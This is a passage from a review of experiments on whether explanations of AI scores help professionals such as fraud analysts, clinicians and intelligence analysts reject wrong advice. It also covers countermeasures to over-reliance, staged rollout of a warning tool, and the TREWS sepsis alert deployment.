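On these figures, the score made analysts less accurate, and the explanations recovered part of the loss. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes this recovery as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. None of the three explanations restored the accuracy analysts had with the details alone, although all three let them decide faster.

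The artificial fraud rate may have distorted the results. Half the payments were frauds, but with the score on the screen, the analysts marked about 77 percent as legitimate, as would be reasonable at work. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment at the real rate for reviewed payments, 15 percent, using 500 new payments for each version of the screen. They also let the analysts pass suspicious payments to a senior colleague, as they could at work.

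They also replaced accuracy with a measure of money lost. At a fraud rate of 15 percent, an analyst who approved every payment would be right 85 percent of the time, which is better than the real analysts managed with any version of the screen. The new measure, percent dollar regret, compares the revenue lost through wrong decisions with the revenue from perfect ones. With the weights that Amarasinghe and colleagues chose, it is:

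regret = (0.8*R* + 3*F*) / 4*L*

Here *R* is the value of legitimate payments that analysts rejected, *F* the value of frauds they approved, and *L* the value of all legitimate payments. Approving a fraud counts nearly four times as much as rejecting a legitimate payment of the same size, because a legitimate customer who is rejected may pay another way. If all payments were the same size, approving everything would give a regret of about 13 percent.

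| What the analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 |
| Details, score and a real explanation | 9.7% to 11.6% | 80.9% to 83.2% | 58 to 67 |
| Details, score and randomly chosen inputs | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 |
| Details, score and irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 |

Analysts worked faster with the score and passed 2.2 percent of payments to a senior colleague, compared with 5.9 percent without it. Adding an explanation slowed them down without detectably improving their decisions. SHAP contributions added 16 seconds per payment, which would come to more than two hours over a batch of 500. The explanation method with the highest accuracy, 83.2 percent, also had the highest regret, 11.6 percent. The differences in regret could be due to chance, but they show how a team that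 looked only at accuracy could choose the wrong method.

The explanations in the last two rows served as placebos. One listed inputs at random, and the other listed useless ones, such as the seconds in the time of payment. Analysts noticed that something was wrong, because they reported lower confidence and rated the information as much poorer, but their decisions were about as good as with real explanations. With real explanations, they said they were sure of 27 to 36 percent of their decisions, compared with 24 percent when they saw only the score, but they did not pass fewer payments to senior colleagues. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* includes a similar check, shuffling the contributions in ten cases without telling the clinicians. Any team that tests a display could easily do the same.

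Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave analysts more to read but nothing new to act on. In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked instead for software that would rearrange the screen around the relevant details, so that they would not have to scan everything, and show how the highlighted inputs compared with past decisions.

Both experiments relied on three analysts, who saw the versions in roughly the same order. Practice may explain some of the speed they gained between the first and second stages. SHAP was the first explanation they saw, so they may have been slower with it partly because explanations were unfamiliar, and by the end they may have learned to ignore explanations altogether. The second experiment is still the better guide for a warning desk, because its fraud rate, choices and costs resemble those in real work.

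### When the model itself is wrong

The largest trial tested whether explanations help professionals notice a bad model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw heatmap explanations, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used.

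Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them, but the margins of error overlap widely, so it is unclear whether heatmaps helped. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. This difference, 2.3 points before rounding, could be chance, since its margin of error runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Even a 7.2-point improvement would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

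Some heatmaps contained evidence that a model was biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted a high risk of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density, which is a sign of age but not of pneumonia. To spot the fault, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted areas were bone, work out that the model was picking up age, and conclude that its advice was worthless. A rule tree would have shown "aged 80 or over" in words. More clinicians would probably have objected to that, although the trial did not test it.

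Written cases also prevent clinicians from observing the patient, which is one of their best checks. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, which used invented patients, notes that clinicians could not see skin changes or unusual responses as they would at a bedside. The study may therefore overstate how often a biased model would mislead doctors in a ward. Many conflict analysts, by contrast, work only from reports.

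Professionals can gain from a good model even if its explanation adds little. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent without help, 87.7 percent with an AI's prediction and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a heatmap. Only the first improvement was statistically significant. The surgeons went through these stages in a fixed order, so practice could have contributed to either gain. Still, the experiment is one of only eight studies in the review, about one in six, rated as having a low risk of bias.

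Some medical studies report better decisions when advice came with an explanation. In one described by Amarasinghe and colleagues, five anaesthesiologists used records of past operations to identify patients at risk of low oxygen during surgery. They did better with a model's score and its SHAP contributions than with their own knowledge alone. Nobody saw the score without the contributions, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation helped. The result still supports giving anaesthesiologists the whole tool, which may be enough for a hospital choosing between that and nothing.

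*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* likewise found that explained advice made people more accurate at assessing patients remotely. This result is useful to someone whose clinicians ignore a good tool, but all the advice in the test was correct, so it doesn't show whether explanations would also make people follow wrong advice more often.

### Taking part of the advice

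Most of these experiments recorded only whether experts followed or rejected a recommendation, which leaves out much of what experts do with it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive-care clinicians treat four patients with sepsis on screen and asked them to think aloud. An AI recommended doses of fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers chose moments when its recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done for similar patients, to give participants a reason to question it.

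Clinicians sometimes ignored the AI and sometimes trusted it, but they often followed one part of its recommendation and rejected or postponed another, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiation. For example, a doctor might start the vasopressor but delay the fluids until the next blood test. A study that recorded only "followed" or "not followed" would misclassify this decision either way. Analysts at the conflict desk might likewise accept that tension is rising in a district but not that an armed group is preparing an attack. They might then put the district on the watch list without requesting a field team, and a log with only two options would not capture that.

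The clinicians saw four versions of the screen, one for each patient. The first had no AI, the second gave the AI's recommendation in words, and the third added a chart of the measurements that had most influenced how the model classified the patient. The fourth ranked five possible treatments and coloured each according to how often clinicians had chosen it for similar patients. The researchers added this version after noticing that the model often rated several treatments almost equally, so showing only the top one would have made a near tie look like a firm recommendation.

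Participants were generally more confident in the AI when it gave explanations, but they all saw the four versions in the same order, so growing familiarity could have caused the increase. Sivaraman and colleagues also couldn't tell whether decisions improved, because nobody knows what would have happened to these patients under another treatment. They could only compare each choice with the AI's recommendation, the treatment the patient had received and the choice a majority of senior doctors made without AI.

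Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a more interactive display. It plots how a patient's risk changed between visits. Clinicians can click on any factor behind the score to see its history, and a language model writes a short summary. Sixteen clinicians in China used it to estimate the risk of death within a year for dialysis patients, or of premature birth in multiple pregnancies. Each judged five cases with the display and five with the same patient data but no AI.

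The display lowered participants' ratings of mental workload from 47 to 42 out of 100 and raised their confidence from 3.3 to 3.7 out of 5. Both changes were statistically significant. The researchers compared accuracy for only eight of the kidney clinicians, who were right in 29 of 40 judgements with the display and 25 of 40 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the model alone was right on eight of its ten test cases. With the display, the five senior clinicians' correct judgements rose from 14 to 20 out of 25, while the three junior clinicians' fell from 11 to 9 out of 15. That drop of two judgements is far too small to establish that the display helps experts but misleads beginners.

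In screen recordings of 12 clinicians, senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as junior ones, and moved more often between a patient's history and current state. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the senior clinicians were testing the model's logic. Interviews support this interpretation, and it may well be right, but where clinicians rest the mouse does not show what they are thinking.

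Clinicians who could check the reasons behind the risk scores found faults as well as strengths. One said the display's emphasis on sodium and a hormone had widened her thinking, because she normally looked at other measurements. Another lost trust when the written summary attributed the risk to a digestive disease that was not in the patient's record. Several found the risk curve cluttered after adding a few factors. These reactions are more useful to a designer than the average trust score of 5.2 out of 7, because each identifies something to keep or change.

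The study compared the whole display with no AI at all, so it does not isolate the effect of the explanations. That would require another group that saw only the score. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* uses this kind of design, randomly assigning 101 physicians to no advice, a language model's standard answer, a list of competing diagnoses or step-by-step reasoning.

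### How the results compare

The table sets the explained version against the same tool with less explanation wherever the researchers tested both.

| Study and field | Professionals | Comparison | Trust or confidence | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salehi and colleagues, airport security | 146 officers | More or less transparent tool | Trust 4.62 v 4.18; no clear difference on a second scale | Accuracy 77% v 75%, not significant |
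| Salehi and colleagues, intelligence | 23 analysts | More or less transparent tool | Trust 5.11 v 4.42, not significant | Report score 2.82 v 3.33, not significant |
| Mehrotra and colleagues, policing | 12 retired officers | Text and pictures, or other versions | Trust 61 v 41 | No form of explanation helped |
| Jesus and colleagues, fraud | 3 analysts | Score with or without explanation | Not compared | Accuracy 57–60% v 51%, not significant |
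| Amarasinghe and colleagues, fraud | The same 3 analysts | Score with or without explanation | Sure of 27–36% v 24% of decisions | Regret 9.7–11.6% v 8.9%, not significant; slower |
| Jabbour and colleagues, medicine | 457 clinicians | Advice with or without heatmap | Not in the main results | Good model: +4.4 v +2.9 points; biased model: −9.1 v −11.3 |
| Sivaraman and colleagues, intensive care | 24 clinicians | Four displays in a fixed order | Confidence in the AI rose | No known right answer |
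| Zhu and colleagues, kidney care and obstetrics | 16 clinicians; 8 for accuracy | Whole display or no AI | Confidence 3.7 v 3.3 | Accuracy 72.5% v 62.5%, not significant |

The quality of the model mattered more than the field or the explanation. Good advice raised accuracy by 2.9 points among hospital clinicians and 5.2 points among neurosurgeons, and heatmaps were associated with further gains of 1.5 and 0.8 points. Biased advice lowered the hospital clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, or about two points less when heatmaps were shown. All three estimates slightly favour heatmaps, so a small benefit is plausible, but it is far too small to make up for a bad model. An owner with a limited budget should spend it first on checking the model's errors.

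Differences between fields are harder to interpret, because the studies in each field used different tasks and explanations. Medicine has the largest samples and the clearest gains from AI advice. Fraud detection has the most realistic measure of cost but only three analysts. The evidence on intelligence work comes from 23 people who each wrote one report. It does not show that explanations improve intelligence analysts' judgements, and it provides very little evidence that they don't.

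There is no convincing evidence that any one explanation format works best. Heatmaps show which parts of the input influenced a model, but users must work out why. Lists of contributions name the inputs, but in the fraud experiment they added little to what analysts could already see in the payment details. The transparent tool for intelligence analysts let them open the original documents to check them, but it also had the confusing bubbles, and the experiment tested all the features together. The links to sources may have helped while the bubbles did harm.

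How much the extra time matters depends on the job. Two extra seconds per face could lengthen an airport queue, but a conflict analyst with 115 alerts a year could spend another ten minutes on each and lose less than three working days. For the analyst, slower decisions are a minor drawback if the extra reading ever leads her to reject a bad alert or keep a good one.

### Rule trees, partial matches and adjustable parameters

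None of these experiments tested a rule tree. Like a rule tree, the lists of contributions name the inputs behind a score, but they do not show how the inputs combine. The auditors in Ye and Johnson's experiment saw a trace of reasoning steps, which is closer to a rule tree, but the experiment measured only whether they accepted the advice.

None of these studies showed users a partly matched scenario either. The ranked treatments in intensive care came closest, since they showed alternatives side by side with how often clinicians had chosen each, but they did not show which evidence was missing or what would count against the leading option. Users of the transparent tool for intelligence analysts had to choose between several plausible causes of the threat. The tool grouped documents by topic, but users had to piece the evidence together into a pattern themselves.

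Adjustable parameters are also missing. Clinicians using the kidney and obstetrics display could choose which factors to plot, but this changed only what was plotted. Zhu and colleagues plan to let clinicians change values such as laboratory results and see how the predicted risk changes. This what-if analysis would vary the patient's data but leave the model's weights and thresholds fixed.

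## Why explanations can increase over-reliance, and what reduces it

Few of the professionals in those experiments became better at rejecting wrong advice when it came with an explanation. Larger experiments, mostly with paid online participants, suggest three reasons. Users may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the tool is competent, the explanation's detail may distract them from the case, and they may read it mainly to confirm what they already think. Explanations can reduce over-reliance, but mainly when they make a wrong answer easy to spot.

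### Reasons as a sign of competence

Suppose the conflict desk's tool lists three reasons beside a district's score of 60, and all three come from one copied news report. An analyst may trust the score more simply because the tool gives reasons, when checking them would have lowered that trust.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020; final version 2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so nobody could excel just by following it. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument for the answer.

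On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI alone 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 percent, and those who also saw the words behind its answer reached 88 percent. The explanation barely changed accuracy because it led people to accept the AI's answer more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. The same happened on the law questions, where one of the researchers had written an argument for each wrong answer that was as concise as the argument for the right one.

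The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of seeming competent, because a highlighted sentence could also lead someone to stop reading before the part of the review that contradicted it. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by about 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes.

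### Detail that crowds out the check

There is better evidence that detail can distract people. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) reports four online experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with help from a statistical model, which was a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some people saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the model's estimate. Both groups received the same estimate for the same apartment, so any difference in their answers came from the display.

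Seeing the weights of the two-fact model helped people predict its estimates, but it did not make them follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their answers. Participants then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $1.05 million for the bathrooms alone, so its estimate was much too high. People who could see the weights stayed closer to that estimate than people who could not, even though the weights showed where the error came from. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, produced the same result.

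The extra numbers may have distracted people from the odd layout. Another possible explanation was anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one already has in mind. Participants had first guessed the model's estimate, and those who saw the weights guessed well, so they may have stuck to a figure that was too high. The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step, and people who saw the weights still did worse. The gap nearly disappeared when red text pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Distraction is therefore the better explanation, since people corrected the model once they noticed what was odd.

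An analyst looking at a full rule tree could make a similar mistake. She might follow the arithmetic from branch to branch and overlook that 13 of the district's 14 protests took place outside one factory. Displaying that fact on the screen would probably help her more than displaying the branch weights. The apartment experiments used lay people, though, and a regional expert may notice an odd pattern without a prompt.

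### Looking for confirmation

Even data scientists can misread charts that explain a model. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a set of income data, a model trained on it, and charts explaining the model. Some participants received charts of SHAP contributions, and others received charts from a model that adds up a separate curve for each input. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they had changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which produced a senseless jump in predicted income at that age.

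Only 4 of the 11 participants questioned the jump. One was not sure why it was there but decided that it "makes sense". Another compared averages in the same faulty data, got a matching result and concluded, "All's good!" On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems in the exercise but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One showed the competence effect, saying that the tool was very transparent and "that makes me trust it more".

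Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. For about half of the participants, the researchers rearranged the labels on the charts so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. The rearranged charts made these people less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did, and few people in either group voiced suspicions. One participant who saw the rearranged labels explained why a college education, a full-time job and marriage pointed to a high income, and said this made "actual sense". More experienced data scientists were less likely to accept nonsensical charts.

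This research comes closest to isolating the search for confirmation with the rearranged labels, because people built a plausible story around false reasons. But everyone saw some kind of chart, so we can't tell from the study how many faults people would have missed without charts. Some participants also judged the model ready because its accuracy figures looked good, a reason unrelated to the charts. Some further evidence comes from the retired police officers who valued advice that matched their own answer. Analysts would also be seeking confirmation if they tuned a score's parameters until it looked right.

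### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Recent reviews suggest that explanations add little to average accuracy. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. AI advice with an explanation improved performance by about half a standard deviation compared with no help, but by 0.09 standard deviations compared with AI advice alone. When studies at high risk of bias were excluded, the latter gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. No type of explanation clearly did better than another. Because Haag measured accuracy and not reliance, an average near zero could mean that explanations had no effect or, as in the beer reviews, that they improved accuracy when the advice was right and reduced it when the advice was wrong.

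Telling people afterwards whether they were right may also matter. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025; revised August 2026) re-analysed 74 studies, comparing people working with an AI against the better of the people alone or the AI alone. The combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse when people received explanations but no feedback on the outcome, and 0.3 better when they received both, though the uncertainty range for the second figure includes zero.

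Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and their participants beat both the AI and unaided people, but they did just as well without explanations. Feedback alone therefore does not guarantee that an explanation will improve performance. The pattern is still discouraging for a conflict desk, whose analysts see explanations immediately but may wait two years for the outcome. Practising on past cases would give them some of the missing feedback.

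Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment, reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, in which 228 evaluators screened 48 new ideas alone, with an AI's recommendation, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions made under heavy mental load, explanations increased reliance on the AI instead of strengthening the evaluators' own judgement. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues also warn that written rationales may lead evaluators to reject promising but unconventional ideas. In earlier work from the same project, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) found that rationales swayed subjective assessments at every level of expertise, so experience may not protect analysts from being swayed by a well-written rationale.

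### When explanations make checking cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022; final version 2023) argues that people weigh effort against reward when deciding whether to rely on an AI, so over-reliance is not an unavoidable human weakness. A user can do the task unaided, check the AI's answer with the help of its explanation, or simply accept it. Accepting takes no effort but risks an error. If checking the explanation is as much work as doing the task, the explanation gives the user no new reason to check. An explanation should reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to verify. On this account, many earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations saved people little work.

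They tested this with 731 people online, who had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. The AI was right 80 percent of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong. On small and medium mazes, the path made no detectable difference. On large ones, 50 squares by 50, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers. Written directions for the same path ("left, left, up") did not help, presumably because following them took nearly as much effort as solving the maze. In another version, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Raising the bonus for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

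Vasconcelos and colleagues did not find that people who received written directions accepted more wrong answers than people who received no explanation. This also counts against the idea that any explanation makes a tool seem competent, since that should have led people to accept more wrong answers. Seeming competent may matter more when an explanation is persuasive, as the law-test arguments were, than when it is a tedious list of turns.

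A simple formula applies the same reasoning to a rule tree. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is false, *d* the chance that a check would expose a false alert, *L* the time lost by following one, and *c* the time the check takes. The check is worth making if:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

At the conflict desk, 99 of 115 alerts are false, so *p* is 86 percent. Suppose that duplicated reports, wrong dates and similar faults account for 30 percent of the false alerts, and that following up an alert takes an eight-hour day. The left side is then about 124 minutes. If the analyst needs three hours to track down the original reports, it is reasonable to skip the check. If links from every line of the tree to its sources cut the check to ten minutes, she has a clear incentive to make it, even if she is no more diligent than before.

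But checking an explanation proves more in a maze, where a path that crosses no wall must lead to the right exit. A rule tree can give a false alarm even when all its findings are true. If checks remove 30 of the desk's 99 false alerts, 85 alerts remain, and violence follows 16 of them, or 19 percent. An analyst who has just confirmed every report behind an alert may feel far more certain than that, which is another reason to keep showing on the screen what share of alerts come true.

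The blue path also required information about where the AI had gone wrong. A warning tool with that information could correct the score itself. Realistically, a tool can mark findings that look suspicious, such as two reports with nearly identical wording or a protest count that comes almost entirely from one place. This is closer to the red text about the odd apartment, and the analyst still decides whether the finding is wrong.

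### Countermeasures and their costs

**Judging before seeing the score.** Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they accept advice. They analysed the answers of 199 people online who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to click a button to see it, and others had to wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers compared these designs with two that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

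When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64 percent of the time in the immediate designs and 48 percent in the slower ones. They found the right ingredient 8 percent of the time in the immediate designs and 27 percent in the slower ones. People without any AI found it 49 percent of the time, so the slower designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

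Across all the questions, however, accuracy in finding the ingredient was about the same, at 57 and 56 percent. People using the slower designs must therefore have lost about as much accuracy when the advice was right as they gained when it was wrong. That trade is worthwhile only if following a wrong score does more harm than ignoring a right one. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among the three slower designs, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer judging first to a 30-second wait. People found these designs more complex, and those who resisted wrong advice best tended to like and trust the system least. On the whole answer, including the replacement, only people who enjoy mental effort improved significantly when the advice was wrong.

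The third apartment experiment also supports judging first. About 1,000 people priced all 12 apartments before they saw the model, and those who later saw its weights corrected its large errors as well as anyone else. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not randomly assign people to judge first or not, so the evidence comes from comparing separate experiments. In a pilot, they found that people who could see the two-fact model's weights began to give first estimates close to the model's, apparently because they had learned the weights. An analyst who knows the rule tree by heart may do the same, in which case her first judgement would not be an independent check.

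A further problem at a warning desk is that cases arrive as alerts, so the analyst already knows what the tool concluded. The owners could mix districts without alerts into the queue and hide which districts have alerts until the analyst has recorded her judgement. Reviewing 30 extra districts a year at ten minutes each would take five hours.

**Evidence for and against.** In the review experiments, some participants saw highlighted words supporting both possible answers. Compared with highlighting only words that supported the AI's answer, this made participants in the pilot study less likely to follow wrong advice, but it helped them less when the advice was right. Bansal and colleagues then tried showing both sides only when the AI's confidence was below its median. In each set of 50 reviews, seven of the AI's eight errors were in this low-confidence half. People agreed with the AI less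 often on these reviews, but their accuracy did not rise significantly, possibly because doubting an answer is easier than finding the right one.

For a district's rule tree, the evidence against a high risk score might be that peacekeepers are still present and that broadcasts contain no threats. Presenting both sides gives analysts more to read and requires more work from the experts who write the scenarios.

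**Uncertainty and past errors.** In the review experiments, showing a confidence figure alone worked about as well as showing it with any of the explanations. Every version of the AI's help included the figure, so the results do not show how much it contributed. The AI's original confidence figures were unreliable, so the researchers corrected them using a separate set of reviews with known answers. A desk with 16 true alerts a year has little data for such a correction. In the meal experiment, adding a confidence figure to the explanation did not significantly reduce over-reliance.

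A record of past errors on similar cases may be easier to understand. The screen could show, "Of the last eight alerts with this pattern, one came true." Neither the review experiments nor the meal experiment tested this, and eight cases are too few for a precise estimate. The true rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 50 percent. Larger groups give steadier figures but include less similar cases, so the display should show which cases it counted.

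Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, but they did not test this. The click-to-see design in the meal experiment was different because it hid the advice as well as the reasons. If only the reasons are hidden, a busy analyst may never open them, so it is safer to hide the weights and arithmetic but keep warnings about odd or missing data visible.

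All the direct tests described here used paid online participants. None of the professional experiments described earlier isolated the effect of any one of these measures on accuracy, and Kaur and colleagues studied professionals without testing a remedy. Experts have more knowledge to help them catch errors but may have less patience with a forced delay, so the online results could understate or overstate how well these measures work for them.

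### Choosing a countermeasure

The owners should first check a sample of past wrong scores to see whether an analyst could have detected each error from the information available at the time. If analysts almost never could, the owners should work on the model or the threshold, because on-screen countermeasures will not help much. If one detectable fault keeps recurring, such as duplicated reports, the software should correct or flag it.

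For the remaining errors, the choice depends on how much time analysts have for each case and how serious a mistake would be. The table gives reasonable starting points.

| Time per case | Mistakes are cheap to reverse | Mistakes are costly |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Score and warnings about odd inputs; everything else on demand | The same, but cases with a warning or low confidence go to a colleague who has time to judge them before seeing the score |
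| Minutes or more | Main reasons with links to sources; weights and arithmetic on demand | The analyst records a judgement first, then sees the score, the evidence for and against, linked sources and past errors |

How widely a team can use a wait also depends on its number of cases. A 30-second wait adds more than four hours to a batch of 500 payments, so a fraud team could reserve it for large payments. The conflict desk gets few enough alerts to use it on every one.

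The owners should decide separately about cases without an alert, where over-reliance means accepting a low score that is wrong. At the conflict desk, violence follows in only 4 of 1,885 districts without an alert. If early warning of one outbreak is worth 30 days of an analyst's time and a check would expose 30 percent of the misses, a check of an average district justifies at most about nine minutes. Spending nine minutes on every district would take about 35 working days. That time would be better spent on districts where several indicators are unknown or a local expert disagrees with the low score, since misses are probably more common there.

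The owners should then add one countermeasure at a time and test it on both right and wrong scores, because a measure that makes analysts reject every score will also reduce over-reliance. After that, they should watch how analysts use it. If analysts asked to judge a case before seeing its score begin to answer within a few seconds, or write "unsure" every time, they are treating the step as a formality. In that case, the owners should limit it to cases where a mistake would do the most harm, or drop it.

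## Putting the tool into service and keeping it credible

A tool that does well in a test can still fail in daily use, where data arrive late, analysts are busy and events change. Its owners can find many of these problems with little disruption by introducing it in stages and setting a condition that must be met before each new stage.

### From prototype to daily use

| Stage at the conflict desk | What happens | Condition for moving on |
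|---|---|---|
| Silent running, three months | The tool scores live data, but the analysts do not see the scores | Data arrive on time, and the number of alerts is close to what back-testing predicted |
| Joint review, monthly | Analysts and developers go through hits and misses | Developers have fixed the faults that keep recurring |
| Training, half a day | Analysts practise on past cases, including ones the tool got wrong | They can spot the known faults in new cases |
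| Staged alerts, three months | Two regional teams receive alerts | They can handle the alerts in the time available |
| Full service | Everyone receives alerts | On a date set in advance, the owners keep, change or withdraw the tool |

In three months of silent running, the tool would produce about 29 alerts for the invented desk, and violence would follow about four of them. That is enough to reveal a broken data feed but far too few alerts to measure precision, which has to be measured on past cases. The analysts should meanwhile keep their own watch list, so that the owners can later see which districts the tool flagged before the analysts did. The owners also have to decide beforehand what to do if a silent score points to a massacre. They could let a duty officer who takes no part in the comparison see the highest scores and pass on anything urgent.

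The joint review should start from a list of outbreaks of violence, not from the alert log. Otherwise the group will overlook violence that both the tool and the analysts missed, because it left no alert or note. The group should also review a random sample of false alerts.

Training should include convincing alerts that were based on one copied news report and silly-looking alerts that proved correct. It should also include ordinary cases, because analysts who see mostly failures may stop following the tool even when it is right.

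Alerts can start as a mark in a list analysts already read, with interruptions added later for the highest scores. Before launch, the owners should write down which results would make them switch the tool off, because later they will have money and reputations invested in it. The safest default is for the tool to lapse on the decision date unless someone makes the case for renewing it.

### TREWS in five hospitals

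The best-documented deployment followed much the same steps. TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, is a learned model that looks for sepsis in hospital patients' electronic records. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) describes its introduction at five Johns Hopkins hospitals. The team set each hospital's threshold to catch 80 percent of the sepsis cases in its past records. The alert ran in the background while educators met the staff, then went to a pilot group, and finally to all emergency and inpatient units. Weekly emails reported how many alerts each unit received and what staff did with them.

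TREWS puts an icon in the patient list and does not interrupt. A doctor who clicks on it sees the measurements behind the alert and can record whether the patient has sepsis.

Over two years, TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 31,591. It caught 82 percent of the 9,805 sepsis cases that researchers later identified from the records. Clinicians recorded a judgement on 89 percent of the alerts, compared with 6 to 45 percent in most earlier studies of such tools. They confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of the alerts they judged.

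These counts also show how well clinicians separated true alerts from false ones. Clinicians confirmed 71 percent of the alerts they judged for patients who had sepsis by the researchers' definition, and about 25 percent of the others. About 27 percent of the judged alerts were true by that definition, compared with 51 percent of the confirmed ones, so the clinicians' judgments added information. But clinicians also dismissed 29 percent of the true alerts, and were more likely to do so when the patient was young or lacked the usual symptoms, which is when a warning could be most useful.

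The median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed an alert within three hours than when clinicians dismissed it or did not respond in time. In a companion study, Adams and colleagues (2022) followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alerts a clinician had confirmed within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7 percent.

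The study did not randomly assign patients to a prompt response. Doctors can confirm obvious sepsis quickly, and would probably have treated it quickly without the alert. Clinicians were also less likely to respond promptly when their unit had many alerts, and a busy unit may treat patients more slowly for other reasons. Statistical adjustment removes only the differences that the records capture. Every patient in the mortality comparison had an alert, so the comparison can't show how many would have died without TREWS.

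Suchi Saria, a senior researcher on the project, founded Bayesian Health to sell sepsis monitoring based on this work. The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared the company's monitor by May 2026. In September, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, had approved an add-on payment for it. The evidence on deaths had changed little by late 2026. The company says that sepsis patients are 18 percent less likely to die when clinicians act on its alerts in time, but this figure comes from the 2022 study and has the same weakness.

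Randomised evidence on sepsis alerts is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of 11 studies, found only three that measured results in real care. In one of these, a trial in Thailand that randomised groups of patients, 68 percent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60 percent under standard care. This makes it more plausible that alerts speed up treatment, though by less than the TREWS comparison might suggest.

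### The Epic Sepsis Model

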